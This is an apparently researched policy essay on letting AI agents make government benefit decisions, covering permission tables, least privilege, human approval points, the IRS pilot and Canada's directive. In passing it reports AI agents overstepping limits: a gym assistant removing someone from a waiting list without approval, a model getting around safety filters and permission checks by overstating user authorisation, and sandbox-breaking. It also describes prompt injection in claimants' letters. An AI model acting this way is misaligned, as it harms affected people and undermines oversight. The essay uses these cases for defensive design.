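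The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what an official could lawfully do, but failing to take them doesn't by itself invalidate the program's decisions. Parliament of Australia gives the government's reason, which is that doubt about the validity of thousands of daily decisions could disrupt payments to people who rely on them. This is a fair concern for payments, but the rule protects automated refusals equally.

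### Should a program exercise discretion?

The usual argument for automation is that officials are slow and inconsistent. The Attorney-General's Department lists complicated and frequently amended legislation, high staff turnover and work pressure among the causes of error. A well-designed program can apply the current rules in every case within seconds. Mark Butler, the minister responsible for the NDIS, argued that automating basic administration would free staff to work with people, according to Campaspe News' *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms*.

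Consistency is the better argument for discretionary decisions. Two claimants with the same excuse may get different answers because their caseworkers use different private rules of thumb. A standard operating procedure would give them the same answer. The agency must publish a draft at least seven days before making the procedure, which is short notice, but the public never gets to read a caseworker's rule of thumb.

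The most detailed case against automating discretion comes from Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the May version of the bill. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised it. They imagine a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. A program can look up whether someone is a citizen, but whether she is at risk of poverty depends on her circumstances, and a simple program will miss any that its designers didn't think of. They doubt that more sophisticated AI would do much better, because it relies on patterns in data and unusual claimants don't fit them. That part of their argument is weaker now that language models can read and respond to what a claimant writes, though a model may still give it the wrong weight.

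Automating discretionary decisions is also open to a legal objection. When Parliament gives an official discretion, it expects her to consider each case on its merits, and courts can overturn decisions in which she mechanically followed a policy. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that automated systems may restrict discretion in this way. Similarly, Parliament let officials choose whether to cancel the unemployment payments of Australians who broke the rules, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. Brennan and colleagues note that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful in 2025. The NDIS law deals with the legal objection by authorising fixed answers in advance, but it doesn't help people whose cases needed a different answer.

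Officials' decisions do not set a very high standard for machines to meet. Brennan and colleagues report that 73% of the NDIS appeals the Administrative Review Tribunal dealt with in 2024–25 ended with a change to the agency's decision. People who appeal are more likely than others to have received a bad decision, so the overall error rate must be much lower, but leaving discretion to staff clearly doesn't guarantee that they use it well. A trial in which programs and officials decided the same discretionary cases would be more informative than either side's general arguments.

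In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making in the scheme. A complete ban would be hard to apply to routine payments, given 660,000 claims a day. Brennan and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which a program could exercise discretion only for the clear benefit of the person affected. They point out that all the examples in the government's original memorandum were refusals. The revised memorandum added the approval of assistive equipment, which would fit their rule.

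Their line is more sensible because it reflects the harm each mistake can do. If a program wrongly accepts the cleaner's excuse, the office loses some money, but if it wrongly rejects her excuse, she may lose her flat. The rule would need one addition, because an office can later reclaim a payment it made by mistake. An automated approval clearly benefits her only if the office can't demand the money back a year later.

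### Australia's missing general law

A royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for government automation in 2023, after the unlawful Robodebt scheme. The government consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025 and later asked the Attorney-General to develop it. There was still no framework in September 2026, when a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing. The public often can't tell whether an agency automates decisions. iTnews reports that the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to do so and found that only four disclosed that they did.

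Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, let people override high-risk automated decisions and give those affected a fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards. The government has the votes to block the bill in the lower house.

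Parliament has dealt with aged care separately. The Senate passed a bill to make the funding tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it. By September, there was a way to override the tool, but Kate Chaney MP complained that it covered only "clearly incorrect" results. An assessor who thought a result was somewhat too low would presumably have to accept it.

### Who should grant the power

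The NDIS law divides the power to automate between Parliament, the minister and the chief executive. Brennan and colleagues object to the minister's power because in theory it would let the government automate the whole scheme without another Act. The government says it can't yet list every section suitable for automation because some of the systems are still being designed. Brennan and colleagues see this as a reason to wait, because Parliament can't judge whether automation is appropriate until it knows what the system does.

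Letting a machine make adverse decisions that involve judgement should require an Act of Parliament. A bill needs the votes of both houses, while a minister's instrument stays in force unless one of them acts to disallow it. For a program that checks dates of birth, a new Act would be a lot of trouble for little protection.

A legislature can also consider too late whether to allow an AI system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) warns that many US state leaders start planning how to introduce AI before they have decided whether to use it at all. Refusing permission is expensive once an agency has paid for a system and trained its staff.

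The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US Congress approve certain systems individually before the government uses them. Congress would first choose high-risk areas and prohibit AI there by default. To use a system in one of them, the president would submit a proposal describing the model, its safeguards, its permitted uses, who may operate it and which later changes are allowed. Congress could then amend the proposal and pass an ordinary law exempting that system. Testing and some narrow systems would need no special approval. Officials who knowingly broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties.

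The institute compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Congress lets agencies hire ordinary staff without a vote, partly because one bad employee can do limited damage and the others may refuse unlawful orders. A single AI system could do the work of a whole department and might never refuse one, so the institute thinks choosing the system may matter as much as choosing the department's head.

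The proposal's suggested areas include criminal investigations and prosecutions, but it would not cover much of the government. Of the benefit agent's eight possible actions, only the referral for prosecution comes close to falling within those areas. They were chosen because the proposal is meant to prevent political repression, but courts can also act too late to prevent the harm from suspended payments.

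Congress might not be capable of the job. The institute admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and proposes a new research office to give members technical advice. Even with good advice, Congress could never vote on every benefit system and all its updates. It could more realistically approve a type of adverse action once and specify which later changes need a new vote. Giving a payment tool to an agent that could previously only read files should require one.

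## How permissions are written and enforced in software

Suppose the law lets the benefit office's agent reduce a payment if the claimant's earnings have risen. Before a program can enforce that limit, the office has to specify which payment the agent may reduce, by how much, on what evidence and until when.

### Three overlapping limits

Every action the agent might take has to pass three limits. The law determines what the office may do by machine at all. The agency's policy determines what the office lets its agents do, which is usually less. The task's grant is the part of this that a caseworker hands to the agent for one job, such as sorting out the cleaner's March wages. The agent's effective action space is the overlap of the three:

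effective action space = law ∩ agency policy ∩ task grant

Each set contains specific actions, such as lowering one claimant's payment by 40 euros from May. Suppose the law allows any reduction that the evidence supports, the policy lets agents lower a payment by at most 50 euros a month, and the grant covers only the cleaner's file. A cut of 40 euros to her payment is in all three sets. A cut of 400 euros is outside the policy, and a cut of 40 euros to her neighbour's payment is outside the grant. Because an action has to be in every set, a caseworker could allow the cut to the neighbour's payment by extending the grant to the neighbour's file, but no grant can allow the cut of 400 euros.

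Software can compare a request with the policy and the grant because both exist as data, but it can't do the same with the law. The office's lawyers read the statute and write a policy that they believe fits within it. If they have misread the statute, the program will apply their mistake in every case.

### A permission table for the benefit agent

Suppose a caseworker assigns the cleaner's file to the agent on 7 April. The office might give the agent these permissions:

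| Action | Object | Amount limit | Condition | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Her file and her tax data for February to April | None | A caseworker has assigned the file | 30 April |
| Request documents | The claimant, at her confirmed address | Two requests | She has at least 14 days to reply | 30 April |
| Summarise a reply | Her file | None | The original stays attached | 30 April |
| Send a letter | The claimant, at her confirmed address | Three letters | The letter uses an approved template | 30 April |
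| Lower a payment | Her income support | 50 euros a month in total | She has confirmed the new earnings in writing | 30 April |
| Suspend a payment | Her income support | One month's payment | A named caseworker has approved it, and no new document has arrived since | 24 hours after approval |
| Raise a debt | None | – | Never | – |
| Refer for prosecution | None | – | Never | – |

The program refuses anything the table doesn't list, so the last two rows serve only to show an auditor that the office excluded these actions on purpose. The suspension row covers payslips that arrive after a caseworker has approved a suspension but before the system carries it out.

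To illustrate how the table works, suppose the office withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every extra euro a claimant earns. On 9 April, before the cleaner has replied, the agent takes the tax figure of 1,600 euros at face value and submits a request to lower her payment by 400 euros. On 16 April, she reports on the office's online form that February's pay came late and that a new shift will raise her monthly wages from 800 to 880 euros. The agent then submits a request to lower her payment by 40 euros. A program between the agent and the payment system runs the same checks on both requests.

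| Check | 9 April: lower by 400 euros | 16 April: lower by 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the agent that has the file? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the grant still in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the table list this action on this payment? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the month's total within 50 euros? | No | Yes |
| Has she confirmed the earnings in writing? | No | Yes, on the form |
| Result | Blocked | Allowed |

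The request for 400 euros never reaches the payment system. The agent might then try eight cuts of 50 euros, so the limit has to apply to the month's total, which the program has to track.

The check for written confirmation is only as reliable as the data it uses. If the agent could decide that a letter counted as confirmation, it could meet the condition by misreading the letter. The office therefore relies on a form field that only the claimant can fill in. Zhou and Zhang similarly separate sources that may inform a decision from sources with the authority to make it. The cleaner's employer can tell the office when it paid February's wages, but it can't add itself to the list of permitted recipients by asking in its letter for a copy of her benefit file.

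### When the software enforces less than the rule

The benefit agent described earlier wrote to the cleaner's employer even though it was permitted to write only to her. Zhou and Zhang show how this can happen when the rule is correct. In their example, a policy lets an agent send one approved summary to one named person. The system gives the agent a credential, a digital pass that the mail service checks, but the credential records only that the agent may send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and delivers the message to whatever address the agent supplies.

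They therefore set a condition for the whole chain from the written policy to the final action:

effects the software allows ⊆ effects the approved policy permits

Software meets this condition if it blocks every forbidden action, even if it also blocks some permitted ones and so prevents some useful work. Allowing even one forbidden recipient violates the condition. A program can test the condition automatically if the policy and the tools' effects are both described precisely enough and no route bypasses the checks. This is realistic for a payment tool, which changes a number in a record. It is harder for a letter tool, because a letter to a permitted recipient can still disclose forbidden information.

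Tools also change after the office approves them. If a supplier's update made the letter tool send each draft to an outside translation service, the tool would keep its name and inputs, but under the old permission it would now disclose the cleaner's earnings to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe what each tool reads, sends and changes, so that an office can compare versions. These contracts are still a direction for research, so for now an office has to get the information from its supplier.

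### Giving an agent only what it needs

Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, means giving a person or program only the access that a task needs. It is central to the guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates the risk of excessive permissions with an invented purchasing agent. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's access. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery. Security engineers call a program misused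 in this way a "confused deputy", because someone without access gets it to act for them.

The agencies go well beyond least privilege, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out nearly the whole permission table, since even reading the cleaner's file exposes sensitive data. The advice is not binding, so an office in one of the five countries could still use agents for these tasks, but it would have to explain why it had disregarded its own government's security experts.

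An agent may have too many permissions even if it uses all of them, because the permissions it needs depend on how it plans to do the job. The benefit agent could investigate the March mismatch by asking for two payslips or by collecting six months of bank transactions. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so checking only for unused permissions would not reveal a problem. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set currently granted, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. If several qualify, it should also weigh how much access and disclosure each involves. Asking for payslips would probably compare much better than collecting bank transactions.

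#### Separate identities

Like Singapore's framework, the joint guidance recommends a separate identity for every agent. It also recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents, so that systems can refuse any that aren't listed. If three benefit agents shared a key, the log couldn't show which of them had lowered the cleaner's payment. Anyone who stole the key could also do everything all three could.

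#### Read and write access

An office can also assign reading and writing to separate agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the benefit office, one agent would read incoming letters without access to payments, while another would submit payment changes without seeing the letters. This helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, hoping a model will follow them. Instructions hidden in a claimant's letter might mislead the reading agent, but that agent couldn't change a payment.

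The separation is incomplete because the second agent still works from what the first one passes on. Some research systems therefore track data after an agent has read it. CaMeL, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, separates the part that plans the work from the part that processes data, and records where each value came from. Before a tool runs, CaMeL can then check whether the tool may use a value that came from an outside letter.

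Read access also needs limits. Permission to read the cleaner's tax record doesn't include permission to send it elsewhere, and using another company's online service to summarise the record would send it to that company.

### Expiry, withdrawal and delegation

The expiry date in the table protects the cleaner if everyone forgets about the grant, but only when the software checks that date. In another invented example from the joint guidance, the software checks a customer-support agent's permissions only once, at startup. After an attacker compromises one of the agent's components, the agent keeps using the results of that check to access customers' accounts. The agencies recommend checking permissions for every request and using credentials that expire when the job is done.

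Withdrawing a permission early is harder. If the caseworker cancels the grant on 20 April, the program can refuse the agent's next request, but the office can't recall a letter it has already sent. A payment change waiting in the overnight queue will also go through unless the payment system can cancel it.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action has happened. Suppose the agent asks to lower the payment by 40 euros and the payment system doesn't respond. If the agent tries again, the cleaner may lose 80 euros. Engineers usually prevent this by attaching the same identifier to each attempt, so the receiving system can recognise repeats. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents undermine this method because they may change their plan after a failure. The benefit agent might instead request two cuts of 20 euros with new identifiers. It is safer to count the first 40 euros against the monthly limit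 until the payment system reports what happened. Both smaller cuts would then fail, because only 10 euros of the limit would be left.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents. IMDA advises that nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That isn't enough when agents delegate, because limits that are correct for each agent can add up to too much. If the benefit agent gave two helpers its 50-euro limit, together they could lower the payment by 100 euros. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared count, from which an agent must reserve an amount before it acts. Checking what is left and reserving it have to happen in a single step, or two agents could reserve the same 50 euros. The joint guidance adds that every delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who passed on what, and that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

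### Instructions in the prompt

If the office only wrote "never lower a payment by more than 50 euros a month" in the agent's instructions, a capable model would usually comply. But if the model requested a 400-euro cut anyway, the payment tool would carry it out.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an example of this kind of gap at an Australian gym. In 2026, a customer's AI assistant altered a booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed someone else from a waiting list, which the customer hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't undo. Both actions were technically possible, so the gym's rule about advance booking didn't stop the assistant.

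Newer models are better at staying within bounds. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone to break out of its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). When Anthropic monitored its own use of the earlier Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but at a similar rate, an agency handling hundreds of thousands of claims a day could see them every day.

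A program outside the model should therefore check amounts, dates, recipients and file numbers, and Singapore's guidance likewise prefers limits built into the system. Instructions are better for things a program can't check exactly, such as writing politely, looking for late wages before suspecting fraud, or asking a caseworker when a letter is unclear. Telling the model about the 50-euro limit also makes sense because it prevents pointless requests. The protection comes from the limit outside the model, and it works only if the software actually waits for approval where the table requires it.

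### What existing permission systems offer

An office that wants to buy such controls will find a large gap between research and products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 papers and systems that let users set permissions for agents. It sorts them by how users state their rules, how the software translates those rules and how it enforces them. Michael and Roesner excluded nine others that didn't deal with agents, didn't let users set the permissions or didn't describe a concrete system.

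Twelve of the 21 systems required little work from users, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven expressed the rules in formal, mathematically precise terms. Twelve enforced the rules predictably, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. These groups overlap, but no system did all three. The combination matters for a benefit office because its policy staff need to understand the rules and its claimants need them to work every time. None of the 21 had a proof that its enforcement software was correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

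The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These mostly let users choose between approving a stream of requests themselves and having another AI model review them. A reviewing model can handle rules that nobody can state exactly, but it may decide the same request differently on different days, and an attacker can try to fool it. Some settings were less strict than they appeared. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to take back access to a folder in an existing session.

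These products are made for individuals, and they change quickly, so the faults may be gone by now. The researchers also couldn't see the companies' code. A public office should probably use the findings as a list of tests to run before signing a contract, starting with whether it can withdraw a permission while the agent is working.

### Rules that put off the decision

Good enforcement doesn't help much if the rules allow everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

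One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had allowed eight actions in advance and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Average number of approval requests | Excessive actions blocked |
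|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every time (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI model, but this adjusted difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

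The rules failed mostly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that involved private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know what would come up that day, so it was understandable that they kept their options open.

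It isn't clear why this group also approved more of the excessive actions it was asked about. The experiment compared three complete designs, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar among the earlier participants, who were all assigned at random. A benefit office has lawyers and knows its cases far better than these participants knew their simulated day, so it should write better rules. It could still make the same mistake by filling the condition column with "a caseworker approves". The cleaner's table uses that condition only for suspensions.

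Yan's paper also shows a weakness of rules written in plain language. Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" requires working out which tools delete things, and Yan had a language model do this from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. An office with a few dozen tools can avoid this problem by having a person list by name the tools each rule blocks.

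### What permissions cannot express

A permission can depend only on facts that the program can check when the agent makes a request. For example, the program can check that a cut is 40 euros and that the cleaner has filled in the form, but not whether the cut is fair.

Whether a decision is fair often depends on how other people were treated. Suppose the agent lowers payments promptly when cleaners report extra shifts, but asks office workers for more evidence first. Each request could pass every check in the table, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared thousands of files. The office could forbid the agent to read a claimant's nationality or occupation, but details such as an address or irregular working hours may reveal much the same information.

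The table lets the agent read the cleaner's letter, but it can't ensure that the agent gives the letter the right weight. It also can't enforce legal standards such as "reasonable" or "in hardship" unless the office replaces them with something a program can measure, which changes the standard. The office can require the agent to attach a payslip to every request to lower a payment, and the program can check that the payslip is there. But the request will still pass if the agent has mistaken February's wages for March's.

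## Where human approval belongs in a case workflow

Unlike the program that checks the agent's requests, a caseworker who opens the cleaner's payslips can see that half the March money was pay for February. But her time is limited, and if she also had to approve every file the agent opened and every reminder it sent, she might approve the suspension without checking it. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, warns of the same risk with personal AI assistants, whose users may stop reading confirmation requests if they get one for every trivial step. The office therefore has to choose which steps its agent can't take without a person's approval.

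### Five tests for an approval point

Human approval is most useful before adverse actions. Wrongly suspending a payment can leave the recipient unable to pay rent, while wrongly increasing it only costs the office money. An office that can manage only a few approvals should use them for actions that take something away.

The office should also ask whether it could undo an action's effects as well as the entry in its records. It can't recall a letter sent to the cleaner's employer, so someone should read an unusual letter before it goes out, even if the letter takes nothing from her directly.

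If an action involves discretion, the approver has to decide whether it is sensible for this claimant, but if the law fixes the result, she only has to check the facts, which is quicker.

An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A caseworker who misunderstands how to treat late wages gets only her own files wrong, but an agent may make the same error for every claimant whose employer pays late. Approving that many actions individually would take a lot of staff time. The scale is therefore a reason to approve the general rule before the agent starts and to limit how many actions it can take in a day.

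The last test is whether the action affects the person before anyone can hear an appeal. If the office suspends the cleaner's payment from 1 May and her rent is due on 3 May, an appeal in July can restore the money but can't get her back the flat she lost in the meantime. US courts weigh similar considerations when they decide whether someone should get a hearing before losing a benefit. An office can sometimes change the timing instead of adding an approval. If a debt notice gives the cleaner 60 days to object, and nobody collects anything until the office has answered her, a mistake may cause her only some worry and an afternoon of paperwork.

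Official guidance tends to be less specific. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a technical standard for agents, tells agencies to keep a human "in the loop", where they usually approve actions in advance, or "on the loop", where they watch and can step in. The standard also calls for human review at key stages and human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, but agencies must decide which actions those are.

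As a rule of thumb based on the five tests, an official should individually approve each adverse action that involves discretion or could do serious harm before an appeal. For all other actions, the office can compare what reviews cost with the harm they prevent.

### When an approval is worth its cost

An approval pays for itself when

p·d·h > c + (1 − p)·f·w

In this inequality, p is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, d is the share of those wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and h is the harm a wrong action would do. The left side is the average harm that a review prevents. On the right, c is the cost of a review, f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and w is the cost of each wrongful block.

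Suppose a US agency uses an AI agent to propose debt notices and reminder letters. The figures here are invented. Of the agent's proposals, 4% are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Each review costs $15. Reviewers also block 10% of the correct proposals, and each of these mistakes costs $50.

If a wrong debt notice does $2,000 of harm, a review prevents 0.04 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $48 of harm on average. The review costs $15 + 0.96 × 0.1 × $50 = $19.80, so approval is worthwhile. If a wrong reminder letter does $20 of harm, a review still costs $19.80 but prevents only $0.48 of harm, so it isn't worthwhile. With these figures, a review breaks even when a wrong letter or notice does $825 of harm.

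Whether human approval is worthwhile for debt notices also depends on what share of the wrong notices reviewers catch. If they caught fewer than about 25%, approval would cost more than it saved. An office that has never measured this share therefore doesn't know whether its approvals are worth having.

A more accurate model can also change the result. If only 1% of proposed debt notices were wrong, a review would prevent $12 of harm and cost $19.95. Under the formula, the approval would no longer be justified, although a wrong notice would be just as bad for the person who received it.

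### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for rights. If no statute authorises the benefit office to automate a suspension, EU law requires meaningful human involvement, whatever the cost. A claimant may also have a right to give her side before she loses anything, and the office can't refuse to hear her on the grounds that it is poor value.

It also requires someone to express h in money. The cleaner's lost rent has a price, but her fear of eviction and her child's change of school don't have an obvious one. An office that leaves them out will set h too low, and it has some incentive to do so because it pays for the reviews while the claimant bears most of the harm.

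An average error rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of claimants with steady wages and 12% of those with irregular wages, who make up a fifth of the total. The average is 4%. If a wrong action does $700 of harm, a review prevents $16.80 of harm on average, which is less than its $19.40 cost, so the office would drop the approval. For people with irregular wages, however, a review prevents $50.40 of harm. The cleaner would lose a safeguard that is worthwhile in cases like hers because the agent is usually right about office workers.

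The formula undervalues some reviews because it treats each action separately. A caseworker who finds one suspension caused by late wages can report it, and the office can correct the agent before it makes the same mistake in a thousand other files. The formula also overvalues reviews if the office doesn't include the harm from delay in c. For example, if approvals take a week, every correct payment increase arrives a week late.

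The office can still use the formula to find reviews that waste time, such as those of reminder letters. It should be much more reluctant to use it to justify removing the approval step before a suspension.

### The benefit agent's eight actions

The tests give different answers for the eight actions open to the benefit agent.

| Action | Adverse? | Effects hard to reverse? | Discretionary? | Repeated at scale? | Felt before an appeal? | Approval |
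|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | No | No | Hardly | Yes | No | None, once a caseworker has assigned the file |
| Request documents | Only if she misses the deadline | No | Slightly | Yes | Only through the deadline | Approve the template and deadline once |
| Summarise the reply | Not by itself | Not if the original stays attached | Yes, in what to include | Yes | Through later steps | None, but check it before any adverse action |
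| Send a letter | Usually not | Yes | Depends on the content | Yes | Sometimes | Approve templates once and other letters individually |
| Change a payment | If it goes down | Partly | Depends on the law | Yes | Yes, if it goes down | Approve a policy for increases and small confirmed cuts; approve larger cuts individually |
| Suspend a payment | Yes | Often | Often | Yes | Yes | Approve each one |
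| Raise a debt | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on when collection starts | An official decides each one |
| Refer for prosecution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | An official decides each one |

Approving each summary would require reading the full reply, which would defeat the purpose of summarizing. But deciding what to include involves discretion, and a misleading summary can cause harm several steps later. The office can leave summaries unapproved as long as the caseworker who considers a suspension reads the original reply.

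The office should treat increases and cuts in payments differently. Making the cleaner wait for someone to approve an increase would probably do more harm than an occasional overpayment, provided the office doesn't later demand the money back without warning. The small cuts that the agent's permissions already allow don't need individual approval either. A cut will reduce the cleaner's income before she can appeal, but it follows from earnings she has confirmed. In the invented case, the law also fixes how much benefit she loses, so a caseworker would have no judgment to make.

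The office's permissions bar the agent from raising debts or referring anyone for prosecution. For debts, an office could reasonably let an agent propose the notice and have a caseworker approve it, especially if nobody collects the money while an objection is open. Prosecution involves so much discretion that the official should form her own view from the evidence before she sees a recommendation.

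### The US tax agency's pilot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting an agent that would leave the final decision to an employee. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports how Jim Clifford, an IRS director responsible for checking tax returns, described the tool on 13 November. The agency's existing models flag unusual returns, and the agency then compares these with other data to find those with a high risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would take over some of the work that follows. It would organise letters to and from the taxpayer, read and summarise the reply, "build a case", and pass it to an employee when it was ready for a decision. Clifford said people would always make the judgements. He gave no date for putting the agent into regular use.

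Salesforce, the software company that supplied the agency's earlier agents, has described similar limits. In Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), a Salesforce representative said the company's agents were not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money.

The pilot puts the approval just before the action that could hurt someone, as the tests recommend. But by then the agent has influenced which evidence the employee will notice. Kerry Thornhill illustrates the problem in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). In her hypothetical case, a taxpayer explains that she has moved house and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary reads "address documents provided". An employee working through a queue reads only the summary and keeps the hold on the taxpayer's return. The taxpayer can't tell whether anyone saw the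 employer's letter.

Thornhill could not tell from Bracken's article whether IRS employees will receive the original pages or only the summary. The pilot may avoid the problem by giving them the original pages, but the promise that a person will decide doesn't show that it will.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) offers a theory of how this can happen without an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Each does competent work, but an important doubt gets weaker at each step until the executive can no longer see it. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". The theory concerns company executives, and Hill did not test it in an experiment, but it could plausibly apply to a benefit office.

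Suppose the agent first notes that the cleaner's employer may have paid February's wages late. In its summary, it calls the difference "not yet explained", and in its recommendation it says only that her income was twice what she reported. The case then looks clear to the caseworker who approves the suspension. Giving the caseworker a longer report wouldn't necessarily help. Hill points out that a long report can bury important doubts that a short summary can preserve.

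An office could require the agent to list every document the claimant sent, including those it didn't use, and to give the best innocent explanation for the mismatch. The caseworker could also read the claimant's reply before seeing the recommendation. In complicated cases, the office might add an earlier approval point where a caseworker decides whether the agent has collected enough evidence. She could then ask for February's payslip before anyone proposes a suspension.

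Reading the original documents takes longer, but it can prevent enough additional harm to justify the added cost. In the invented debt-notice example, if it raises the cost of a review from $15 to $25 and the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, the average harm prevented per review rises from $48 to $64. The office then spends $10 more per review to prevent another $16 of harm.

Even a careful employee who reviews cases at the end of the workflow can't judge how well the earlier models chose whom to investigate. Clifford described the IRS as "99% accurate" in thwarting identity-theft refund fraud, but that figure doesn't measure how many flagged taxpayers are innocent. For example, if 1% of a million returns were fraudulent and a system classified 99% of both honest and fraudulent returns correctly, it would flag 9,900 fraudulent returns and 9,900 honest ones. Half the agency's actions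 would be wrong if it acted on every flag. An employee who assumed that 99% of flagged cases were fraudulent would read the evidence very differently from one who knew that only half were.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs by estimating the system's impact in advance. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments assign each system to one of four impact levels. They use a questionnaire, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk. The table gives the rules on human involvement from the 2023 version of the directive.

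| Level | Expected impact | Share of risk points | Human involvement in each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | None required |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | None required |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision |

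In the same version, the head of the department must approve a Level III system before it starts operating, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the distinction between Levels II and III. The draft added that people should be able to override a system at every level, and that departments should record overrides and use them to find problems. Under the current rules, human involvement still increases with the level.

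The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies to systems that support an officer at any point in the process, even if the officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department that used an agent like the one in the IRS pilot would therefore have to assess the agent's work on the case file.

Stopping someone's income support fits the description of Level III fairly well, since the effects can be serious and hard to reverse. But the questionnaire won't necessarily place such a system in Level III. The 20 questions about impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risks would score 31% and fall in Level II, where no person has to approve its decisions. This is unlikely in practice, because a benefit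 system also handles personal data, but other answers can still outweigh the effect on the claimant.

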